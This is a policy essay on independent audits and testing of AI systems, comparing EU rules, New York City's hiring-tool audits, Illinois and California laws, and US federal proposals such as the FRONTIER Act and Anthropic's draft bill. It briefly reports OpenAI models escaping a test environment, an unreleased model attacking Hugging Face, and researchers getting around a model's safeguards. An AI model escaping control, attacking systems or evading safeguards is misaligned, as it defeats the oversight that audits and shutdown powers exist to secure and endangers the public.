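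The industry had a better argument about method. It said in its submissions that the science of testing was still developing, and that outsiders could contribute in other ways, such as by advising on internal tests or looking for flaws in return for rewards. Requiring deep access for every evaluator might have created more security risks than useful findings. The industry also complained that generous time, computing budgets and engineering support went well beyond normal practice. They did, but changing normal practice was one of the drafters' aims.

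On the other side, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that testers of general-purpose models have so much discretion over methods that a company can easily bias the outcome. They also argued that small firms can be worse off without independent testing. A carmaker can usually demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up building on a large company's model has to take the terms it is offered. If nobody independent has tested the model, the start-up either bears the risk or pays for tests that the developer could afford far more easily.

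I find this persuasive for companies that build on other people's models, but less so for a small company that trains a powerful model of its own. Soder and Oueslati expect that a legal requirement would enlarge the market for evaluators and lower their prices. That would eventually help such a company, but the first companies to comply would pay the higher early prices.

They proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. There was talk during drafting of removing the requirement, but the final version kept it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the result and asked for legal protection for evaluators and more detailed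 guidance.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

Supporters of outside assessment often point to the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Article 37 requires every platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties such as handling complaints, explaining how it recommends content, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to elections or children.

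The platform chooses its auditor, but the auditor can't have sold it related consulting in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The first reports came out in late 2024, and large accounting firms did most of the audits. EY audited services belonging to Google and Meta, whose financial accounts it also audited. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist, audited Wikipedia.

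An auditor rates the platform's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and one negative rating makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must then carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't. Several platforms, including X, received a negative overall opinion. This is limited evidence that auditors will criticise the clients who pay them, because a platform that fails one minor duty out of 50 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 30, so a negative opinion causes little embarrassment.

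An auditor can check whether a platform answered complaints on time, but it is harder to judge whether the platform met its duty to reduce risks to elections, because the law doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. When the Commission drafted its audit rules in 2023, accounting firms objected that they could hardly give firm assurance without agreed benchmarks. The final rules describe how to conduct an audit but don't set many of those benchmarks. EY's reports relied partly on the platforms' own definitions of ambiguous terms in the law, so a platform that defines a duty narrowly can pass an honest audit.

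The Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, while the law was still a proposal, that auditors could become dependent on a few very large clients. Nobody has independently repeated a sample of the audits, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, so it is hard to tell whether dependence on these clients has made auditors lenient.

So far the Commission's investigations have had more visible consequences than the audits. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly over blue "verified" badges that misled users. It had opened that investigation in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before X's first audit report appeared.

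Under the 2026 amendments, a very large platform's risk assessment and yearly audit will become the "first point of entry" for examining any AI system the platform contains, though the AI Office can still investigate separately. Accounting firms that audit these platforms will therefore also have to assess built-in chatbots, when they already had no agreed way to measure a platform's risk to elections.

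## Audit laws in New York City, Illinois and California

While Congress was still debating AI audits, some American cities and states passed laws on them. New York City came first, with a 2021 law on hiring software, but few employers have visibly complied. Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. California will officially recognise AI auditors but mostly does not require companies to use them.

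### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, when enforcement began, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer also has to publish a summary of the results and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

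If a tool selects candidates, New York City's rules require the auditor to calculate the share it selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get the group's impact ratio.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the software puts 400 men and 240 women through to the next round. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

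Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool. But rejected women could use that figure in a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law, which gives an employer with a bad ratio a good reason not to publish it.

Many tools give each candidate a score instead. In that case the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all candidates. This can miss bias among the top scorers, who may be the only people the employer interviews:

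| | Men (of 1,000) | Women (of 800) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 540 (54%) | 360 (45%) | 0.83 |
| Scored in the top 5% | 70 (7%) | 20 (2.5%) | 0.36 |

If the employer interviews only the top 5%, women are about a third as likely as men to get an interview, but the published ratio is 0.83, which looks acceptable. The calculation also leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't show whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

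### How employers' discretion emptied the rule

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers for compliance. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company that weights the software's score and an interview at 30% each can therefore treat its tool as exempt. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is exempt and don't have to report the decision.

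An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no such software, or has decided that its software is exempt. The researchers called this "null compliance". They also found that nearly all published impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law. It received two in the first two years, according to *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a review by the New York State Comptroller's office. Rejected applicants rarely knew that software had ranked them, and complaining was hard even for those who did. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

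The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could not confirm them, partly because a company's reasons for treating a tool as exempt are not public.

The current law lets employers avoid an audit without leaving any record of the decision. It would be much easier to enforce if every employer using hiring software had to file a short statement, including its reasons for any exemption, because the city could then check a sample of the exemptions.

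### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Illinois defined the companies it wanted to reach with numbers, which leaves them less room to exempt themselves. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. A company needs an audit if it meets two conditions:

- It has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, including any later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
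- The company and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A company could still miscount its calculations, and outsiders can't easily check the count, but it would have difficulty hiding $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers that train equally large models have to publish basic information about those models but don't need an auditor.

The Act concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. An auditor in Illinois therefore has no duty to check for biased hiring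 or bad medical advice.

Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Starting a year later, large developers must have a published safety framework and hire an auditor every year. A company that crosses the thresholds after that has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which means section 10 of the Act. Under that section, a large developer must:

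- write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

The audit doesn't directly cover the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections of the law. But the framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so if a company ignored its own incident procedure, the auditor should report it.

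The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, such as setting danger thresholds and securing model weights, but the company decides what the thresholds are. If the company commits in its framework to test each model for biological weapons risks before release, and staff skip the test once, the auditor should report the omission. But the company can still pass if staff always run the test and it is too lenient. The auditor's recommendations are also limited to ways of "ensuring compliance".

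A clean report would therefore mean that the company had substantially followed its own rules and the Act's disclosure rules, not that a model was safe. The company may also weaken its framework, as several AI companies have already done with their pledges, as long as it publishes the change and its justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then apply the weaker standard.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, the forum post about New York State's law, warns that penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to write undemanding ones. It proposes that assessors check that the company follows its framework, repeat its tests of what the model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. The first is the only one of these that Illinois law clearly requires.

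The ban on false statements could widen an audit somewhat. If a company publicly calls a model low-risk while its internal tests suggest otherwise, an auditor checking compliance would have to compare the statement with the test results. But the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable at the time and made in good faith, and an auditor would find it hard to show that a company's optimism was unreasonable.

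### Access, independence and penalties in Illinois

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The Act doesn't mention access to the models or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a reluctant company could argue that a compliance audit needs only documents.

To protect its secrets, the company may make the auditor work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for material such as weapons tests, but they could make the audit hard to check afterwards. American inspectors check financial audits by reading the auditor's files, and an AI auditor who had to leave everything behind would have few files for an inspector to read.

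The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor may keep the same client. Nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's checks, whereas engineering colleges did so in Gujarat. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but no official body decides who qualifies. In May, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing in an earlier version of the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added details about who could do the audits and what the audits should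 include.

The report has to describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditor's conflicts of interest. The company has 30 days after receiving it to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but has to describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. The Act gives them no clear right to the full report, although its public records rules provide for the case where they have one.

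The Act has no penalty for a bad report itself, but the attorney general can sue over the violation it describes, such as failing to follow the framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately deep audit to cost about the same amount, so the fine for skipping the first audit might be no more than the price of the audit. Bad publicity would probably worry most developers more than the fine.

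The Act gives the state no power to block or withdraw a model based on an auditor's findings. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which suggests they considered its demands manageable.

### California's voluntary system

On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills. SB 813 lets the state recognise organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* was misleading, because SB 813 states that no one has to hire a recognised organisation or undergo an audit before developing or using AI in the state.

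The final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization (IVO). An applicant must show its qualifications and its proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

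This is a form of accreditation, but an earlier version of the bill went further. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 1 hearing, describes a seven-member commission that would have written two tiers of standards, one for meeting the law and one for substantially exceeding it. Legislators dropped the commission and both tiers in August.

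Recognised organisations may therefore use different methods, and a developer could choose the one with the easiest tests. The agency can discourage this by rejecting applicants with weak methods. It will need technical staff to do so, because easy and hard tests can look similar on an application form.

California's AB 1405 defines a "covered AI audit" as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with California law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). METR probably wouldn't have to register to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, because this tests the model and not the company's controls.

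To register, an auditor has to pay a fee and describe its services, certifications and methods, but it doesn't have to pass an exam. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove an auditor from the register.

Registered auditors may not check their own work. They also may not assign people to audit a former employer within a year of leaving it, if those people had a significant role in what the audit covers. Auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the law also barred them from joining the client for a year afterwards, but the final law doesn't. An auditor who wants a job at an AI company could therefore audit it leniently and apply once the audit is over.

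AB 1405's rules on reports are better. An auditor has to say what it didn't assess and where it lacked evidence or access, so a company could not easily present a brief check as a thorough one. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

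### What happened to the liability protection

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep patient records. A month later, its text was about AI, and it offered companies a large reward for getting a certificate. The amendments in CalMatters' record, together with the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), show how that reward shrank:

| Version | Effect of a certificate or audit if someone sues over injury or damage |
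|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certificate is a defence against liability |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | No protection |
| July 2026 and final law | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The first version would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. A patient injured by a certified medical chatbot might have lost in court even if the certifier had done a poor job.

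Under the final law, a good audit can be used as evidence that the developer was careful, and the injured person can argue that the audit was shallow. This seems a sensible compromise, but it gives developers much less reason to volunteer for an audit. Participation will depend mainly on whether customers or insurers ask for one.

### California's compulsory audits for chatbots

California legislators had tried several times to require AI audits, but in July 2026 the committee reported that no such requirement had become law. Its analysis lists bills on frontier models, health care and companion chatbots whose audit requirements were later removed. One of them, SB 53, became California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which requires a published safety framework but no audit.

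That changed on September 10, when Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). CalMatters reports in its summary of the bill that the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. This requirement puts more personal pressure on the auditor than the Illinois Act, which requires a signature but doesn't mention perjury.

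The public might not see these reports. According to the same summary, California's attorney general can request a report for cause, and reports submitted to that office are confidential. The office of Sen. Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, described the findings more simply as "submitted to the California Attorney General". If the attorney general has to ask first, a bad report could stay with the company until something else raises suspicion. Injured children and their parents can also sue under the California law, according to WilmerHale, whereas the Illinois Act gives private individuals no right to sue.

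California therefore requires outside audits of chatbots that befriend children, but not of the models that might help someone build a weapon.

### New York State and Massachusetts

New York State's RAISE Act could have required audits before Illinois did. An early draft in 2025 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Accounts differ on whether the clause was removed before legislators passed the bill that June or in later changes agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul. The current text, as amended by A09449, requires developers only to describe any use they make of third parties. A company could comply by describing either a three-month evaluation by an expert or an afternoon's work by a paid consultant.

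The Massachusetts Senate has proposed stronger requirements than those in the Illinois law. Its *Senate No. 3224* would require an annual compliance audit and make large developers update a report on their models' risks at least every 180 days. A Senate amendment to an economic development bill would add in-depth, independent safety testing, according to Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill*. Evaluators would assess the models for catastrophic risks every four months, and Anthropic reportedly broke with other large technology companies over the plan (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). The House and the governor would have to agree to the testing requirement for it to become law.

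Testing the models three times a year would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which can miss a danger that the company's framework doesn't cover. It would also cost more and require more evaluators. A fixed schedule could still miss a model that a company released just after one test and replaced before the next, so testing before each major release would guard against the risk better.

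### The objection that no audit profession exists

The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet and two other business groups made the most important objection to these laws. In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted in the committee's analysis, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to hold recognised credentials, owe a duty of confidentiality, and face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct.

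These conditions are reasonable, and the experience of other industries supports them. But the objection is a better argument for creating an auditing profession than for letting AI companies check themselves. The committee reached roughly that conclusion and saw the main obstacle as the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

Supporters also argue that few people will train as AI auditors, and few firms will invest in methods, if audits are optional. Anthropic made a similar point about standards in 2024, when it argued that the way to learn is to "prototype such a regime". New York City's law is modest evidence for this view, since firms did start selling bias audits. But they mostly sold the narrow calculation that the city prescribed, which suggests that auditors will supply whatever the law requires, even if it isn't very useful.

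The shortage should be less serious in Illinois than it sounds, because probably only about ten companies will meet both thresholds, and a few capable audit firms could handle that many. But with so few potential clients, an audit firm that specialises in frontier AI might depend on two or three of them for most of its income.

California's final laws meet some of the business groups' conditions through the register, conflict-of-interest rules and the power to remove auditors. They do less about standards. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few may be available for many AI systems.

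The Chamber of Commerce had criticised the plan for a commission to write standards, arguing that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI, and that established standards bodies consult thousands of experts over many years. The concern about expertise was valid, but the European standards bodies, which use a similar process, had finished only one harmonised AI standard more than three years after the European Commission's request. Frontier models will change many times in the years it takes to reach that kind of consensus.

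The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested a compromise in which working groups would draft individual standards for the commission to approve. The final law keeps working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but their role is to help the agency identify existing standards and decide which organisations to recognise. The Alliance for Secure AI had praised the commission because it could update technical rules without waiting for new legislation. Without the commission, no California body has a clear duty to write the standards that the business groups complained were missing.

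### Conflicting state rules

TechNet also objected that California was adding to a patchwork of state rules. It pointed to Connecticut's pilot programme and an Ohio bill, both involving verification organisations, and warned that a company might face several technically incompatible sets of best practices. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia, but the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the measure the first in the nation.

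Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised and says that together they amount to a de facto national standard. A company can write one safety framework and use most of it in all three states. However, only Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo an audit. WTTW News reports that some advocates opposed changes to the Illinois bill because they had wanted three states to start with the same framework.

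Companies would have to duplicate work if several states each required their own audit. To reduce this, California's law directs the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies have already commissioned for similar rules. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal law or guidance document instead of the state's Act if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict and also require independent audits. Congress could also override state laws altogether.

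The California and Illinois rules on keeping evidence may conflict. California will require registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their conclusions for at least ten years, while Illinois lets a developer stop its auditor from copying, keeping or removing material. An auditor who wanted to use the same work in both states would have to negotiate with the developer to keep enough evidence, perhaps in a locked archive at the developer's office.

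## Proposals for a United States federal testing regime

No federal law requires American AI companies to let outsiders test their models. Several proposals from 2026 would require it, at least for the largest developers. They differ mainly on who could stop a dangerous model and what would happen to state laws like the one in Illinois.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The White House acted first, with an executive order from President Trump on June 2 that kept testing voluntary. The order set up a framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

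Two days later Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by CAISI, the government's testing centre. The IVO would audit them twice a year and have some protection from lawsuits, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

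The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. This drew opposition from both parties. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the override made it worse than nothing as written.

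The sponsors turned the part on frontier AI into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. How much outside checking they need depends on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

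| Developer | Revenue | AI spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment by a licensed IVO |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
| Other | Any | Any | None |

Like the Illinois audit, the yearly audit would check whether the company followed its own safety framework. But the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the auditor would have an explicit right of access to staff and systems. This auditor would not need a licence.

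The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are adequate. It reports to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose, because two honest assessors could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping to cause a pandemic and still disagree about whether its medical benefits justify the risk.

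The bill does better on the assessor's incentives. Commerce must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate precautions, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Commerce can also order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat. But the company still picks its IVO, and Commerce would settle who pays later, in its conflict-of-interest rules. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct.

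The bill has two gaps that its sponsors could easily close. A company must meet both financial thresholds to be covered, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion but sold almost nothing would not need an audit. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after Commerce licenses the first one that can take a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

### Anthropic's proposals, 2024 to 2026

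Anthropic has argued for outside testing for longer than most of its rivals. Its March 2024 essay, *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy*, proposed testing only the most computationally intensive systems and keeping the burden light enough not to disadvantage small companies. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for a federal agency modelled on the FAA, which approves airliner designs.

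On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically evaluate developers and their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

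The government could then block the model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington, D.C. would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

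A spokesperson said the draft contained the proposals that Anthropic had been promoting since June. Unlike the FAA's procedure, in which a manufacturer has to persuade the agency that a plane is safe, the draft would require the government to persuade a judge that a model is about to be dangerous. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic responded to the criticism by promising to revise the bill, including its wording on state laws.

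### Rival plans, and where each stood in December

Other members of Congress put shutdown powers ahead of audits. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action. Mills reports that another bill, the American AI Security Act, followed on September 18 and would add mandatory requirements to the voluntary federal system.

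Some proposals would instead copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that industry funding raises immediate concerns about conflicts of interest. It adds that nobody has settled whether such a body would have guaranteed access to models or depend on each company's permission.

The three most detailed proposals compare as follows:

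| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private IVOs | Private auditors, plus IVOs for the largest developers | Private evaluators |
| Who licenses testers | CAISI | Commerce licenses IVOs only | Nobody, but evaluators register with Commerce |
| How often | Twice a year | Audit yearly, IVO report at least every six months | Periodically |
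| What could follow a failure | Fines | Fines, or an order from the Commerce Secretary to stop | A court order to stop |
| State law | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Override of laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date | Override of some AI laws |
| Status | Discussion draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Under revision, with no sponsor announced |

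Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

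### One model that fails a weapons test

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on March 15. On March 1 an outside tester finds that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that its safeguards are easy to bypass.

Under the June draft, an IVO would test the model during one of its two yearly audits. The IVO's report and the threat of fines would pressure the company to wait. But if the next audit were due in June, the model could be on sale for three months before the IVO examined it.

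Under the FRONTIER Act, if the IVO doesn't consider the risk imminent, it sends the government and the company a report recommending repairs. The company has 14 days to reply and 30 days to publish a redacted version. It can still release the model on March 15, because it doesn't need anyone's approval.

If the IVO considered the risk imminent, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary by March 4. The Secretary could issue a provisional order the next day, which would stop the release at once. The order could cover the whole model or only some uses, such as questions about biology. It would last until April 19 at the latest, and the company could demand a hearing in the meantime. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

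Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would tell Commerce within 72 hours, and government lawyers would have to go to court before March 15. The company could argue that the danger isn't imminent because no known terrorist is using the model. The FRONTIER Act makes this defence harder, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, even if no attack is close.

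Under an agency like the FAA, the company would have applied for approval before March. After the failed test, the agency would withhold approval without having to prove that anyone was in danger.

Published audit findings warn customers, investors and officials, but the company still decides whether to release the model. Under prior approval, the company cannot release the model until the regulator is satisfied, so uncertainty delays the release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders fall between the two because they can stop a release, but only after someone finds a serious danger and the Secretary decides to act.

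### Arguments over prior approval

The most obvious drawback of prior approval is delay. A regulator with too few testers could hold up safe models for months, delaying any benefits in medicine or computer security. Europe's shortage of medical device certifiers caused similar delays. Supporters can answer that testing can be quick if the tests are ready in advance. Britain's AISI ran its Zero Energy test in only four days, though building the test took far longer. The law could also set a deadline for the regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) discusses a milder option in which CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release, within a deadline, but could not block the release.

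An administration with the power to approve models could use it to punish companies, delaying a critic's model while approving a friend's with little scrutiny. Mills reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. The requirement may have been a sensible precaution, but it shows how much officials can already do with laws that Congress did not write for AI.

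The FRONTIER Act includes some safeguards against this danger. The Secretary would have to notify Congress of an order within three days and give written reasons for a final one. The Act's procedure would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, and the Secretary's own department would run the hearing. Anthropic's draft protects companies better, since a judge decides first. Neither bill does much about favouritism, because a Secretary who liked a company could ignore an IVO's warning.

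Critics also fear that approval would entrench the largest companies. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies that it covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). High thresholds answer most of this objection, but they also reduce safety somewhat. Commerce could raise the Act's thresholds but not lower them, so if training became much cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model without an audit.

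The worry about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Chinese developers could keep working while an American company waited, and an American regulator can't stop people from downloading a Chinese model's weights. Supporters can reply that approval would also apply to foreign companies selling in the United States, as it does for foreign aircraft. They can also argue that a few weeks' delay matters less if it prevents a company from releasing a model that terrorists or hostile governments could use. The argument about delay works for the occasional dangerous model, but less well if every model has to wait.

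Approval before release would also come too late to prevent some harms, such as the July attack on Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are broader because they cover development and internal use as well as release.

### State laws and the charge of regulatory capture

AI companies want a single set of national rules, and overriding state law is the main thing Congress can offer them in exchange for accepting audits. The FRONTIER Act would probably end the yearly audit in Illinois, although its ban on "new substantive obligations" could be read to leave older state laws in place. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI, so California's child safety audits of chatbots would probably continue. State attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue for the federal fines.

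The override would take effect as soon as the Act became law, but federal audits would begin a year later and IVO assessments possibly much later. If Commerce were slow to license anyone, states could not fill the gap. Congress could fix this by delaying the override until federal assessments begin.

Critics see such terms as a sign of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its rules to make them serve its own interests. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its safety concerns in the October draft. He also warns that a weak law could prevent a stronger one, because Congress might consider the problem solved.

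The usual reply is that a law couldn't pass without companies' support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, found that the stricter state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass this Congress.

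The CSIS finding also supports the critics, because if only bills close to industry practice pass, companies can limit what the law demands by limiting what they do voluntarily. Still, a company's support doesn't prove that a bill is weak. Anthropic backed audits in Illinois and reportedly stricter testing in Massachusetts, and both would cost it money. Legislators can accept that kind of support without accepting the company's text. The FRONTIER Act already includes licences for the assessors of the largest developers and a way to stop a model before going to court, both of which are missing from Anthropic's draft.
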